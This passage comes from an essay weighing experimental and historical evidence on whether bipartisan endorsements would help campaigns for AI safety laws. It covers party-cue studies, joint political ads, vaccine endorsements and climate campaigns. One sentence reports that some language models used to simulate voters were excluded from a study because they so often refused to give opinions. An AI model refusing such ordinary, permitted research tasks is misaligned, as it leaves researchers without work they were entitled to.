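Cohen probably found larger effects than a campaign would see. He chose students who were strong partisans, and the first study had only 72 usable responses, so each of the eight liberal and conservative ratings in the table comes from about nine people. Other researchers have found that a policy's content matters more than it did in Cohen's studies. The political scientist John Bullock's *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) reports two experiments in which descriptions of a policy affected people's views at least as much as party cues did. Tappin and Mckay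 likewise found that information weakened the influence of cues. Party labels still mattered in all these studies, though less than they did for Cohen's students.

### Both parties, or some members of each

Cohen's reports always put the two parties on opposite sides, so they cannot show what happens when support is mixed. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus came closer to testing this in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013). They asked Americans about drilling for oil and about the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who arrived as children.

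The experiment had 26 groups, the smallest with 44 people. Apart from the control groups, participants read an argument for the policy and one against it, and the researchers varied whether each argument was strong or weak. Some participants read nothing about the parties. Some read that Republicans tended to take one side and Democrats the other, but that members of each party could be found on both. The rest read that the parties leaned the same ways but that the divide was stark, with most members of each party on their party's side. Participants who read about the parties all learned the same party positions and differed only in how united they thought the parties were.

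*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, including Druckman, 2026) summarizes the results. People moved toward their own party's position, and judged the arguments for it to be stronger, only when they had read that the parties were polarized. The original paper adds that polarization made the substance of the arguments matter less and made people more confident in their opinions.

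The milder description, in which the parties may lean different ways but some people in each disagree with their own side, is close to what a left–right coalition tells the public. If a voter comes to believe this because of Hawley and Blumenthal's joint bill, she should pay more attention to the arguments. That would probably help AI campaigners only if their arguments are better than their opponents'. If their arguments are weak, they might do better in a polarized country, where their own party's voters would support them anyway.

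The researchers could tell participants how divided the parties were, but a coalition has to convince people who also hear Trump call the risk a hoax. A voter who sees Hawley and Blumenthal together may decide that the parties are close or that Hawley is unusual.

In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (2014), Toby Bolsen, Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook tested two kinds of bipartisan support separately. They asked people about a real energy law from 2007. Participants read that the law was supported by Democrats, by Republicans, by both parties, or by some members of each party, or they read nothing about who supported it. The researchers combined these five options with three sets of instructions, for a total of 15 versions.

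There were three sets of instructions. One told people that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, another told them that they would have to justify their opinion of the law, and the third gave no such warning. According to Pate and colleagues, people who expected to justify their party affiliation agreed with their party more than the control group did, while those who expected to justify their opinion of the law answered much as the control group had.

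Support from some members of each party reduced the influence of party loyalty, but agreement between the two parties did not. When both parties back a law, loyal Republicans and loyal Democrats can each follow their party and reach the same answer without thinking about the law. That could give a campaign high support and a small gap between the parties, although the agreement might disappear as soon as one party changed its position. When only some members of each party back the law, voters can no longer decide just by following their party.

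A coalition on AI cannot commit either party as a whole, so it can offer support only from some members of each. The energy experiment gives reason to hope that such a coalition would reduce partisan reasoning, though it might not increase support for the policy. The instructions given to participants also matter. A Republican primary is largely a contest over who is a proper Republican, which resembles asking voters to justify their party affiliation. A mixed coalition may have less influence there than at a public meeting where people have to defend their views on the policy itself.

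The broadest test is *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies across countries* (2022), in which Alexandra Flores and colleagues surveyed 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They varied whether a policy came from politicians on the left or the right, from a coalition of the two, or from nonpartisan experts. People preferred policies from their own side to the same policies from the other side. Policies from coalitions and experts had broader support. A US follow-up on sharing vaccines with other countries gave similar results.

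This is the best experimental support for left–right coalitions, because the pattern appeared in countries with very different party systems. It is also good evidence for doing without politicians, since the experts won broad support on their own. This suggests that the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, signed by scientists and executives, might do as well with the public as a list that adds Bannon and Rice. But the researchers could describe their experts as nonpartisan, whereas opponents of AI scientists can point out that they often work for a company with a stake in the rules or take money from a campaign group.

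Political argument can also reduce the influence of scientific evidence. In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (2015), Bolsen and Druckman gave people information about fracking and about carbon nanotubes, which few people had heard of. Scientific information could raise support for these technologies, and politicized versions of it could lower it. Warning people about politicization, correcting it afterwards, and asking them to aim for accuracy each helped restore support. Campaigners could try warnings on AI by telling audiences early that politicians will misuse the evidence. They would not need anyone from the other party, though a warning about Trump might sound partisan coming from a Democrat.

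### When a disliked name costs support

In Cohen's first study, liberals liked the generous plan less when Republicans backed it. They had also read that nearly all Democrats opposed it, so it isn't clear whether they were following Democrats or reacting against Republicans. Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, separated these two effects by citing one politician at a time.

*Polarizing Cues* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2014) reports experiments on immigration reform and housing foreclosures run during the 2008 presidential campaign. For each issue, participants were randomly assigned to read the policy alone, with Barack Obama's support or with John McCain's. A candidate's support did not win over people in his own party, but it made people in the other party less likely to favor the policy. An endorsement from George W. Bush, then president, had a similar effect, lowering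 support among Democrats without changing it among Republicans. Party labels did not put people off the way named politicians did.

This reaction can be rational. In an earlier example with invented numbers, a liberal signed 90% of good AI rules and 60% of bad ones, so his signature raised a voter's confidence in a rule from 50% to 60%. Suppose the same voter thinks Bannon mostly supports policies that would harm her, and would sign 20% of good rules and 60% of bad ones. His signature alone would lower her confidence to 25%. If both men signed independently, her confidence would be 33%, well below the 60% with the liberal's signature alone.

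A surprising endorsement helps win over a voter only if she expected the endorser to oppose the rule for some reason other than its quality, such as a general dislike of regulation. If she thinks the endorser has bad aims, she has reason to take the endorsement as a warning.

Endorsements that repel voters in the other party can reduce support for a bill without producing a party gap. Suppose 60% of each party supports a bill, and a famous politician's endorsement raises support by 4 points in his own party and lowers it by 10 in the other. If two such politicians, one from each party, endorse the bill and their effects add up, support falls to 54% in both parties. The gap is still zero, so a campaign that tracked only the gap would not notice that it had lost a tenth of its supporters.

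The pair could also create a partisan gap. If the left-wing endorser lowered Republican support by only 2 points, 62% of Republicans would support the bill, compared with 54% of Democrats.

Nobody in Nicholson's experiments saw Obama and McCain together, so adding up their separate effects may not give the effect of a joint endorsement. A trusted name might reassure people about the disliked one beside it, or the disliked name might make them wonder why their own favorite had joined. His finding that leaders fail to persuade their own side may also be particular to 2008, because later experiments with Trump and Joe Biden often found that they did sway their own partisans. In that case, a mixed pair would gain more support from each endorser's own party than Nicholson's results imply, which might justify losing some in the other party.

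If named politicians repel people more than party labels do, campaigners should tell voters that "senators from both parties" support a bill and give the names only to reporters and colleagues who ask. FLI did the opposite with Bannon and Sanders. The pair made news because each man's admirers tend to dislike the other, and Nicholson's results suggest that this dislike would lose the cause some support.

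### Approving of bipartisanship and wanting to win

A mixed coalition might also gain approval simply for being mixed, since Americans regularly tell pollsters that they want politicians to compromise. In *Public Preferences for Bipartisanship in the Policymaking Process*, Harbridge, Malhotra and Harrison (2014) used two experiments to test whether people act on this preference, varying whether the parties came together to achieve broadly popular goals. People could recognize a bipartisan process, but their liking for it did not outweigh what they wanted for their own party. Harbridge and colleagues concluded that members of Congress have no electoral incentive to do the hard work of building coalitions across party lines.

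This weakens the argument that left–right coalitions give legislators political cover. A Republican who joins Democrats on an AI bill gets little credit for it from Republican voters, and might have gotten more for a purely Republican bill. In a 2014 piece for Stanford Graduate School of Business, the same researchers noted that the issues they studied were relatively uncontroversial and feared that compromise would do worse on divisive ones.

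But under the Senate's 60-vote rule, the usual alternative to a bipartisan AI law is no law. Harbridge-Yong (the same Harbridge) and Flynn studied that choice in two surveys, one on energy policy and one on gun ownership. Each survey had almost 700 people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The Institute for Policy Research's *Compromise vs. Gridlock* reports that people preferred either a compromise or a win for their own party over gridlock. LSE USAPP's *People can prefer a policy win for the party they oppose* (2015) reports that on energy, they even preferred a win for the opposing party over inaction.

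The reason for the gridlock also affected approval of how Congress handled energy, which was 6.6 percentage points lower when the parties refused to give each other a victory than when they disagreed on principle. On guns, people reacted about the same in both cases. The Institute for Policy Research suggests that people may expect partisan fighting on issues where the parties don't agree on the goal.

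AI could resemble either issue. Protecting children from chatbots looks like energy, because nearly everyone wants the result. A ban on superintelligence will look more like guns if Trump persuades his voters that the danger is imaginary. While people still agree on the goal, a coalition could help by making a refusal to hold a vote look like spite. If Hawley and Blumenthal have agreed on a bill, a leader who blocks it will find it harder to claim that the parties are too far apart. The benefit would be modest. A 6.6-point loss in approval of Congress may not worry a leader whose own seat is safe, and survey respondents were not asked to choose between candidates.

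### How closely a signatory list matches these tests

The endorsers in these experiments were mostly parties, lawmakers and presidential candidates, and voters can infer from their positions what might become law. The famous signatories on FLI's 2025 list differ from these endorsers to varying degrees. Hinton and Bengio are reasonably close to the experts in the COVID-19 study, but the Duke of Sussex has no counterpart in any of the experiments. Bannon is the closest to a partisan leader, though he speaks for a faction and has never run for president. Many voters will need a reporter to tell them which side former officials such as Rice and Mullen come from.

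The Pro-Human Assembly fits the experiments better because its speakers included Blackburn, Roy and Blumenthal, who sit in Congress. Like the endorsers in the energy study, they are some members of each party. Hawley and Blumenthal's joint bill fits better still because it attaches names to a particular policy. The superintelligence statement endorses no particular bill, so a voter could accept it and still not know which bill to support.

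A list also gives less information than many of the descriptions used in the experiments. Cohen's students learned what share of each party supported the plan, while readers of FLI's announcement learn that Bannon signed but not how many conservatives would refuse. If they take him as typical of the right, they may think the parties are closer than they are, and the list may work better than an accurate count of supporters would.

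Everyone in a survey experiment sees the endorsement, usually just before giving an opinion. Most voters may never see a signatory list, so its effect on voters overall would be much smaller than in an experiment, even if the names influenced those who saw them just as much.

These experiments tested endorsements on subjects such as welfare, energy, immigration and COVID-19, so applying their results to AI is partly guesswork. A direct test would show people the same AI bill with no endorsers, with Bannon alone, with Sanders alone, with both, with scientists, or with an unnamed group of senators from both parties. Some people in each group should also read that Trump opposes the bill, because a signatory list has to work even after party leaders have taken a position. Giving people strong or weak arguments, as Druckman and his colleagues did, would show whether the names made them think harder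 about the bill.

Such a test would have to be large. Suppose that about half of each party supports the bill and that a list changes the party gap by five points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a researcher would need roughly 3,100 Democrats and 3,100 Republicans for each version, or about 12,500 people to compare one list with no list. A survey with a few hundred people in each group could easily miss an effect that a campaign would care about.

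A campaign could cheaply test names on voters simulated by language models before surveying people, but the simulated answers may not match human ones. Pate and colleagues tested ten models on four earlier studies with 8,558 human participants in total, including the studies on drilling and the energy law. They measured how well the models' answers matched the order of the human results, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best match was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, and the same model scored −0.26 on drilling and the DREAM Act. The researchers excluded some models from the comparison because they so often returned refusals instead of opinions.

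Most of these were small or older models answering without an assigned political identity. A newer model might do better, but a campaign would have to survey real voters to find out.

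## Whether endorsement effects last and work outside surveys

Experimenters usually ask for people's opinions within minutes of showing them an endorsement and never contact them again. Campaigners need the effect to last until a vote in Congress or an election, and they need some people to act on it, for instance by calling a senator. A few researchers have contacted participants again weeks later, and one team counted vaccinations instead of survey answers.

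### A month after talking to an agreeable opponent

People's party and opinions tend to go together, so it is hard to tell which one others are reacting to. Kim and colleagues separated the two in their chatbot experiment by setting the chatbot's party and stance independently. The chatbot then replied to each participant's written view for up to four exchanges.

The opponent who agreed had the largest effect. Affective polarization fell by 5.3 points (about 11%), mostly because people felt warmer towards the other party. Only about a point of the drop came from feeling cooler towards their own. The distance they saw between the two parties on the issue also fell by 9.6 points, from an average of 49.5.

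Participants kept their own positions when the chatbot agreed with them, as expected, but also when members of their own party disagreed with them. This is discouraging for anyone who expects Bannon to win over Republicans who think AI is harmless. But participants had picked issues they cared about, and many Republicans have probably thought much less about AI.

After about a month, all but one of the effects had faded. The researchers measured this in a follow-up survey of 1,627 participants, which they presented as an unrelated study. People who had talked to a disagreeing member of their own party still thought their party stood further from them on the issue, by 3.9 points, compared with 5.4 points just after the conversation.

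The exception is interesting because a Republican who agrees with Trump about AI is in a similar position when he hears Bannon disagree. If the result carried over, he would keep his opinion but remember that some Republicans disagree. That would help campaigners a little, because voters get a weaker cue from a party whose members visibly disagree. But right after the conversation, talking with a member of their own party who disagreed with them had reduced polarization only among Democrats. Among Republicans, only talking with a Democrat who agreed with them had a clear effect.

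A public endorsement could have less effect than these conversations. The chatbot tailored its replies to each participant, and people typically spent about 30 seconds reading each one. A voter who sees a headline about Sanders and Bannon may spend two seconds on it, and she will feel that an opponent agrees with her only if she was already worried about AI.

Agreement from a real politician could also have more effect, because a politician may lose a primary over it, while a chatbot playing a Republican loses nothing by agreeing with a Democrat. Politicians can also repeat themselves for months, and Kim and colleagues suspect that lasting change would take repeated exposure, though they did not test this. Repeated exposure may be hard to achieve. Even when the chatbot agreed with them, participants enjoyed the conversation less if it played a member of the other party rather than their own,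 and they were less willing to have another like it.

### Two candidates in one advertisement

In 2020 Spencer Cox, a Republican, and Chris Peterson, a Democrat, ran against each other for governor of Utah, and Cox won. During the campaign they made an advertisement together in which both promised to accept the election result and support a peaceful transfer of power. The University of Utah's *Can America's political environment be detoxed?* (2024) describes how researchers tested the advertisement on viewers.

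The test was part of a much larger experiment, reported in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024). Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues invited academics and campaigners to submit ideas for such treatments. They chose 25 of the 252 they received and tested them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans, each of whom saw one treatment or was in a control group. In the table, every outcome runs from 0 to 100, and a higher rank means a larger reduction.

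| Outcome | Average in the control group | Change after the Utah advertisement | Rank among 25 treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for violence against the other party | 10.8 | −2.0 | 2nd |
| Support for undemocratic practices, such as rejecting a lost election | 26.5 | −2.2 | 4th |
| Dislike of the other party | 68.1 | about −2 | 21st |

The advertisement reduced support for violence, the subject the candidates talked about, by two points, or nearly a fifth. It also reduced dislike of the other party by two points, but that was only 3% of the dislike. The treatment that reduced dislike most, a video of British people with opposing politics getting on well, lowered it by 10.5 points.

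Cox and Peterson therefore changed some opinions, whereas Kim's chatbots did not. The candidates had an easier task, because most viewers already accepted the principle they were defending. Both were also party nominees, and each was promising to give up something he might want if he lost. Bannon and Sanders both fear AI, but they make no comparable sacrifice by saying so.

Voelkel and colleagues also tested an endorsement from one side only. Participants read an article that quoted a leader of their own party rejecting violence and undemocratic actions, and reported that more than 90% of the party's supporters did the same. The article reduced support for violence by 1.6 points, nearly as much as the pair did. It ranked eighth of the 25 treatments at reducing support for undemocratic practices, and only six treatments had a clear effect on that measure. This is some evidence that a pair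 works better than a single leader, but the comparison is rough because one group watched a film and the other read an article.

Two more treatments resemble what AI campaigners say. One was a video describing the superrich as the common enemy of most Democrats and Republicans, much as Sanders and Bannon described technology billionaires in Washington. It ranked 23rd at reducing dislike of the other party. The other showed participants how much the two parties' supporters agree on eight policies. It reduced dislike by 3.4 points, while the average treatment reduced it by 5.

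Warmer feelings toward the other party don't necessarily improve people's other opinions. Three treatments that reduced dislike of the other party also increased support for undemocratic practices. If a coalition found that its audience felt friendlier toward the other party, it would still have to ask separately what the audience thought about AI.

Two weeks later the researchers surveyed 8,644 people again, from the control groups and ten of the most effective treatments. On average, 32% of the original effect on dislike remained, as did 53% of the effect on support for violence and 7% of the effect on support for undemocratic practices. If dislike kept returning at the same rate, about 10% of the effect would be left after four weeks. At that rate, the 5.3-point effect in the chatbot experiment would shrink to about half a point, which a survey of 1,627 people could not have detected.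 The chatbot experiment's effects may not have vanished, but what remained was probably too small to be useful.

As governor, Cox later recruited other governors for a campaign called "Disagree Better", in which they recorded announcements with leaders of the opposing party. Robb Willer, the Stanford sociologist who helped run the 25-treatment experiment, also tested these announcements. According to the Standard-Examiner's *Does Trump assassination attempt mean it's too late to 'Disagree Better'?* (2024), viewers reported less hostility, more openness to conversations across party lines and more support for bipartisanship. So the approach does not depend on one pair of candidates in one state, although the announcements were about how to disagree rather than about any policy.

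All these participants had agreed to take part in a study. Voelkel and colleagues caution that people who are not paid to watch may be less attentive, and that they also hear opposing messages.

### Trump's support for the vaccine

Trump recommended COVID-19 vaccines even though many of his own voters distrusted them, which gave researchers an unusual opportunity to study endorsements. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink, Chu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 1,480 Republicans. Some participants saw endorsements from prominent Republicans, including a video of a Trump speech, while others saw an endorsement from the Democratic Party or a neutral message.

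Unvaccinated participants who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 5.7% higher than those of the neutral group and 7.0% higher than those of the group that saw the Democratic endorsement. The Democratic endorsement also made participants less likely to say they would encourage others to get vaccinated. Pink and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to what participants thought Republican politicians wanted them to do. James Druckman, one of the researchers, said in Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans?* (2021) that people followed the Republicans because "they would do what they were told".

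This is closer to obedience than to reasoning that a rule must be good if an unlikely person supports it, and it works only if voters care what the endorser wants. The experiment also doesn't show what effect a joint endorsement would have, because no participant saw Republicans and Democrats endorse the vaccine together.

Other surveys give a mixed picture of Trump's influence. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) tested a Trump video on 387 unvaccinated people who had voted for him. Those who watched it were 85% more likely than the control group to say they intended to get vaccinated rather than that they did not. But *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, a trial with unvaccinated people in April 2021, found only mixed evidence that Trump was especially persuasive to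 conservatives. Its explanation is that people still unvaccinated by then were harder to persuade, and that political argument had hardened their views. That would be a reason to recruit endorsers early, as the AI campaigns have tried to do.

*Endorsements vs. information* reported even less favorable results. In its experiments, endorsements by partisan figures often lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated overall, and Trump's also widened the gap between the parties' supporters. Its participants came from across the political spectrum, whereas Pink surveyed only Republicans and Robertson only Trump voters, so those two studies would miss any support an endorser lost outside his own side.

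### An advertisement in 1,014 counties

Larsen and colleagues tested their Trump advertisement outside surveys in 2,168 counties where less than half the population was fully vaccinated. They chose about half of these counties at random and, from October 14 to 31, 2021, spent just under $100,000 showing the advertisement there before YouTube videos. Viewers could skip it after five seconds, so a news anchor announced in the first three seconds that Trump was urging all Americans to get vaccinated.

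About 6 million people saw the advertisement, twice each on average. Viewers watched at least ten seconds of it in four out of ten showings and all of it in one out of eight. Larsen's team then compared official vaccination counts in 1,014 counties where the advertisement ran with counts in 1,018 counties where it did not.

They estimated that the campaign led to 103 extra first doses in the average county, or 104,036 in total. That works out to about a dollar per vaccination, far cheaper than paying people to get vaccinated. The estimate also implies that fewer than two viewers in a hundred acted on the message.

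The estimate is very uncertain. If the advertisement had no effect, a result at least this good would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more. The result was weaker when the researchers gave large counties more weight. Their main analysis was also not exactly the one they had registered in advance, because they realized only after the campaign that they needed to allow for faster growth in vaccinations in larger counties.

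Another reason for caution is a review, cited by Larsen and colleagues, of 40 field experiments on campaign persuasion that found an average effect of zero. Repeating their own experiment on a larger scale would not easily settle the matter. A researcher would need roughly 9,000 similar counties to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 103 doses with a conventional test, and the United States has only about 3,100. A more precise test would have to follow individual people.

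The timing is also hard to interpret. The estimated total kept rising for about two weeks after the advertisements stopped, then began to fall. Some viewers may only have gotten vaccinated sooner than they otherwise would have, but by then the estimates were too noisy to tell. A brief effect can still matter for vaccination, because a first dose can't be undone even if the person forgets the advertisement a month later. A brief effect could also help a campaign that wants voters to call Congress in the week of a vote, but not one that wants Republicans to keep worrying about AI through years of contrary messages from their party.

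Trump, the endorser in this experiment, was speaking to his own party as its leader. He had far more credibility with the people the campaign needed to reach than any AI signatory is likely to have. In a survey by the same researchers in August and September 2021, 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in his advice about the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor's and 11% for the scientific community's. The advertisement also showed him on Fox News, and YouTube placed it on the Fox News channel more often than on any other.

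But even Trump's influence had limits. The advertisement worked better in counties where he had won less than 69% of the vote in 2016, and it apparently did little where he was strongest. Conservative crowds booed him that fall when he recommended the vaccine or a booster. If his most loyal communities resist even him once they have made up their minds, they are unlikely to listen to Bannon when Bannon contradicts him.

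The experiment did not test a left–right pair either. Biden did not appear in the advertisement, and only 8% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in him on the subject. Something other than Trump's unexpected support may also have persuaded people. The researchers did not run a comparable advertisement without him, and they acknowledge that theirs may have worked simply because it was well made.

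It was also unusually safe to use a divisive figure in this case. By October 2021, 91% of Democrats were already vaccinated, and those who disliked Trump could not undo their vaccinations in protest. Democrats who support an AI bill, however, can still turn against it when they see who else supports it.

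## Earlier issues on which party leaders took opposite sides

American campaigners tried left–right pairings on climate change well before anyone tried them on AI. In April 2008 the Alliance for Climate Protection, a nonprofit founded and chaired by former Democratic vice president Al Gore, began a three-year, $300 million campaign, according to CBS News. Private donors paid for most of it. RBR's *Gore putting green into green campaign* reported that Gore added his Nobel Prize money and his proceeds from the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*.

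### Two couches

In one advertisement, Pat Robertson, a televangelist of the Christian right, sat on a couch on a beach with the civil rights leader Al Sharpton. In another, Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House in the 1990s, sat beside Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker when the advertisement was made. Inter Press Service said the advertisements were meant to show that the threat of global warming could unite leaders who disagreed on virtually everything else. In ABC News' *Al Gore launches campaign to fight global warming*, the Alliance's chief executive, Cathy Zoi, said she hoped to shift public opinion until leaders felt they had to make the issue a priority.

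The pairs asked for very little. In their advertisement, Pelosi and Gingrich agreed that the country "must take action to address climate change", and she called for cleaner energy while he called for innovation, according to PolitiFact. The advertisement ran while the Senate was considering the Climate Security Act, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Grassroots Lobbying Campaign on Climate Bill Runs into FEC Rules*, but the bill failed in June 2008. Time described later advertisements from the same campaign that pressed for a switch to 100% clean energy within ten years, which Gingrich had not called for in his advertisement with Pelosi.

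Gingrich was soon working against Pelosi. Mother Jones (2011), a left-wing magazine, reported that he started a pro-drilling group with oil money and that the group fought the climate bill she championed in the House. Opposing the bill did not protect him from criticism when he ran for president in 2011. A website called NewtandNancy.com accused him of advancing a liberal agenda, and his rival Mitt Romney told a town hall meeting that he was "not planning on cutting an ad with Nancy Pelosi". The crowd erupted in applause, according to ABC News' *Romney Jabs Newt Over 2008 Global Warming Ad* (2011).

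According to The Christian Post's *Newt Gingrich regrets role in 2008 climate change ad*, Gingrich told a radio host that people had misunderstood the ad and that he had only meant to show that conservatives shouldn't be afraid to debate the left. By the end of the year he was calling it "the dumbest single thing I've done in the last few years", according to Scientific American's *On the Loveseat*.

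Gingrich held no office in 2008, so appearing with Pelosi must have seemed to carry little political risk. It hurt him three years later, when he needed Republican primary voters. Bannon can ignore this precedent unless he runs for office, but Chip Roy and Josh Hawley can't. Republicans who remember what happened to Gingrich may also decline invitations to join a coalition, and nobody else would know they had been asked.

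The party gap on climate was already wide when the campaign began. In April 2008, 83% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans said there was solid evidence that the earth was warming, according to the Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans See Solid Evidence of Global Warming* (2009). By October 2009 the figures were 75% and 35%, so the gap had grown from 34 points to 40. The Republican figure had fallen 13 points in the 15 months before the advertisements, from 62% in early 2007, and it fell another 14 in the 18 months after they started.

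These numbers show no sign that the couch advertisements slowed the partisan sorting, but they don't rule out a small effect. Belief also fell among Democrats, and by 22 points among independents, so something besides party contributed, perhaps the recession. The Republican leadership also changed its position during this period. John McCain, the party's presidential nominee in 2008, favored a cap on emissions, but in June 2009, with Barack Obama in the White House, only eight House Republicans voted for one. Any influence the advertisements had on Republican voters was too weak to detect alongside that change.

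AI campaigners began recruiting conservatives at an earlier stage than the Alliance did, before most Americans connected the issue with either party, and have made more specific demands. But like the Alliance, they rely on one sponsor and a few famous people. What followed in Washington was also similar, with the left-wing member of the pair soon backing a bill that the right-wing member had not endorsed.

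### Whether Democratic messengers drove Republicans away

Gore's part in the campaign may have done more harm than Gingrich's could do good. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, drew attention to Gore's role as early as May 2008, when it identified him as chairman of the organization behind the Pelosi–Gingrich advertisement in a complaint about the ad to the Federal Election Commission (Judicial Watch, 2008).

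In *Party Cues in the News* (2020), Merkley and Stecula argue that Republicans became skeptical of climate science largely in reaction to Democrats. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of skepticism from 2001 to 2014 and a yearly one going back to 1986. They also used software to track which politicians' views appeared in climate news. According to Big Think, Republican skepticism tended to rise after Democratic statements supporting climate science increased, but changes in skepticism did not predict changes in the statements.

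That order of events is better evidence than a simple correlation, but a third factor could still produce it. For example, when a Democratic president proposes an expensive climate law, Democrats talk about climate more and Republicans find new reasons to resist, even if they never hear what Democrats say. So Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment in which about 3,000 Americans read a statement of the scientific consensus along with a cue from a Democrat or a Republican. The experiment supported the same conclusion.

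An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, says Republicans mostly heard appeals for climate action from politicians they already opposed. The usual explanation for Republican doubt about climate change is that conservative media and industry groups spread denial, but the essay says the record of mainstream conservative outlets was more mixed.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, also blames political leaders but puts more weight on the ideological cues that conservatives take from the news. He compared climate change with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject a scientific consensus. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their views of evolution, so people who reject evolution apparently don't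 get the idea from politicians.

The lesson for an AI campaign depends on whether Republicans were following their own side or reacting against the other. If they were reacting against Democrats, the campaign should keep Democrats away from Republican audiences, and Bannon would do better without Sanders. If they were following their own side, Sanders does less damage, but Bannon has to compete with Trump. Neither explanation supports showing Republicans a left–right pair. The couch ad on climate change showed them Newt Gingrich, a retired Republican, beside Nancy Pelosi, the serving Democratic Speaker, and it came from Al Gore's organization.

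No politician has yet become as closely associated with AI risk as Al Gore is with climate change. The Future of Life Institute's president is a physicist, and the politicians at its events came from both parties. AI risk would become more like climate change politically if most of the warnings that reach Republicans began to come from Hakeem Jeffries, Chuck Schumer and Sanders, regardless of who appeared with them.

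### Four months of the Green New Deal

The Green New Deal shows how quickly opinion can divide. In late 2018 some Democrats in Congress proposed to get all the country's electricity from clean sources within ten years, modernize its infrastructure and train people for the new jobs. That December, Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues (2018) described the plan to voters without mentioning that its sponsors were Democrats, and 92% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported it. According to Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal*, 82% of those polled had never heard the plan's name.

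The plan then became one of the most discussed proposals in the country, and conservative media, especially Fox News, attacked it repeatedly. When the same researchers asked again in April 2019, Republican support had dropped from 64% to 44%. Democratic support had barely changed, so the gap between the parties had grown from 28 points to nearly 50.

Most of the loss was among conservative Republicans, whose support fell from 57% to 32%. Gizmodo reported that 64% of moderate Republicans were still in favor, which is surprisingly high for a plan so closely linked to the left and shows that an overall figure for Republicans can hide a large disagreement.

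*The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (2019) found that Republicans' opposition was associated with watching conservative media and with having heard more about the plan. It could not show that Fox News changed their minds, because regular viewers are more conservative to begin with and by April also knew more about what the plan contained. They may have learned how much it might cost. But Benegal and Green (2024), in *Cost sensitivity, partisan cues, and support for the Green New Deal*, found little sign that the price of such programs affects people's support, which depended much more on their party.

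The Green New Deal's fate shows that early bipartisan support in polls may not last, but not that left–right coalitions fail, because none ever backed it. In December 2018, polling showed that large majorities of both parties supported the plan. Polls that describe an AI safeguard without naming its sponsors show similar support. AI is far better known than the Green New Deal was, but most voters could not name a single AI bill, and they may first hear of one from a politician who wants to defeat it.

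Carmines and Stimson's estimate for racial desegregation implied that voters took about four years to follow the Senate, but it took only four months for a proposal that a cable channel covered night after night.

### What voters do when their own party turns

Following Republicans through 2019 shows that their opinions changed, but not that party leaders changed them. Slothuus and Bisgaard came closer to showing that leaders change opinions, because they had interviewed Danes about two welfare policies before anyone expected the parties to change those policies. After the 2008 financial crisis, Slothuus guessed that the government would have to make cuts, so he asked a panel of voters about a range of possible ones.

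Two of his guesses came true. In 2010 the center-right government cut the maximum period of unemployment benefits from four years to two, with support from the Danish People's Party. Then, in his New Year's speech, Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen of the Liberal Party proposed abolishing a popular early retirement pension. In both cases, the parties had previously defended the existing rules.

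Aarhus BSS gives the results on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means full support for the cut.

| Proposal | Whose voters | Before the reversal | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the unemployment benefit period | Liberal Party and Danish People's Party | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Abolish the early retirement pension | Liberal Party | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Supporters of other parties kept their opinions. The researchers interviewed the same people each time, so the change can't have come from voters switching parties. In one case less than two months passed between the surveys, which left little time for anything else to cause the change.

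The average voter in these parties already leaned slightly towards the cuts, so the change in opinion was smaller than a full reversal. But Slothuus and Bisgaard found that the parties won over supporters who had opposed the cuts, including some who stood to lose money, and that the effect lasted. Few Americans would feel the cost of a safety test for AI models, so parties there could probably change their supporters' opinions on such tests at least as easily.

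Slothuus thinks the voters changed their opinions because the parties informed them about the issues, not because they followed blindly. If he is right, a coalition could have some influence, because its members can inform voters too, though they can do little about pure loyalty. The study does not show how much influence, since it did not test what happens when well-known members of a party publicly reject its new position.

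During his 2016 campaign, Donald Trump took both liberal and conservative positions on subjects including abortion, guns, health care and the minimum wage. This let Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2018), tell people truthfully that he supported either side.

BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?* randomly divided 1,300 Americans into three groups. One group answered policy questions with no mention of Trump. Another first heard his liberal statements, such as his support for a minimum wage above $10 an hour, and the third heard his conservative ones. Many people moved in whichever direction they were told Trump had gone. The most likely to follow him, whether left or right, were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and, surprisingly, people who called themselves conservatives.

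A later experiment tested whether people resist on subjects they care about. Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, asked 978 people how much they cared about 20 issues, and several weeks later asked for their positions, sometimes adding a liberal or conservative position of Trump's. Among Republicans who did not care about an issue at all, hearing that Trump took the liberal side had the same effect on the average as if 16 in every 100 had switched from opposing the liberal policy to supporting it. Among those who cared very much, it was 11 in 100. (These figures convert the published ones, which are on a scale from −1 to 1.)

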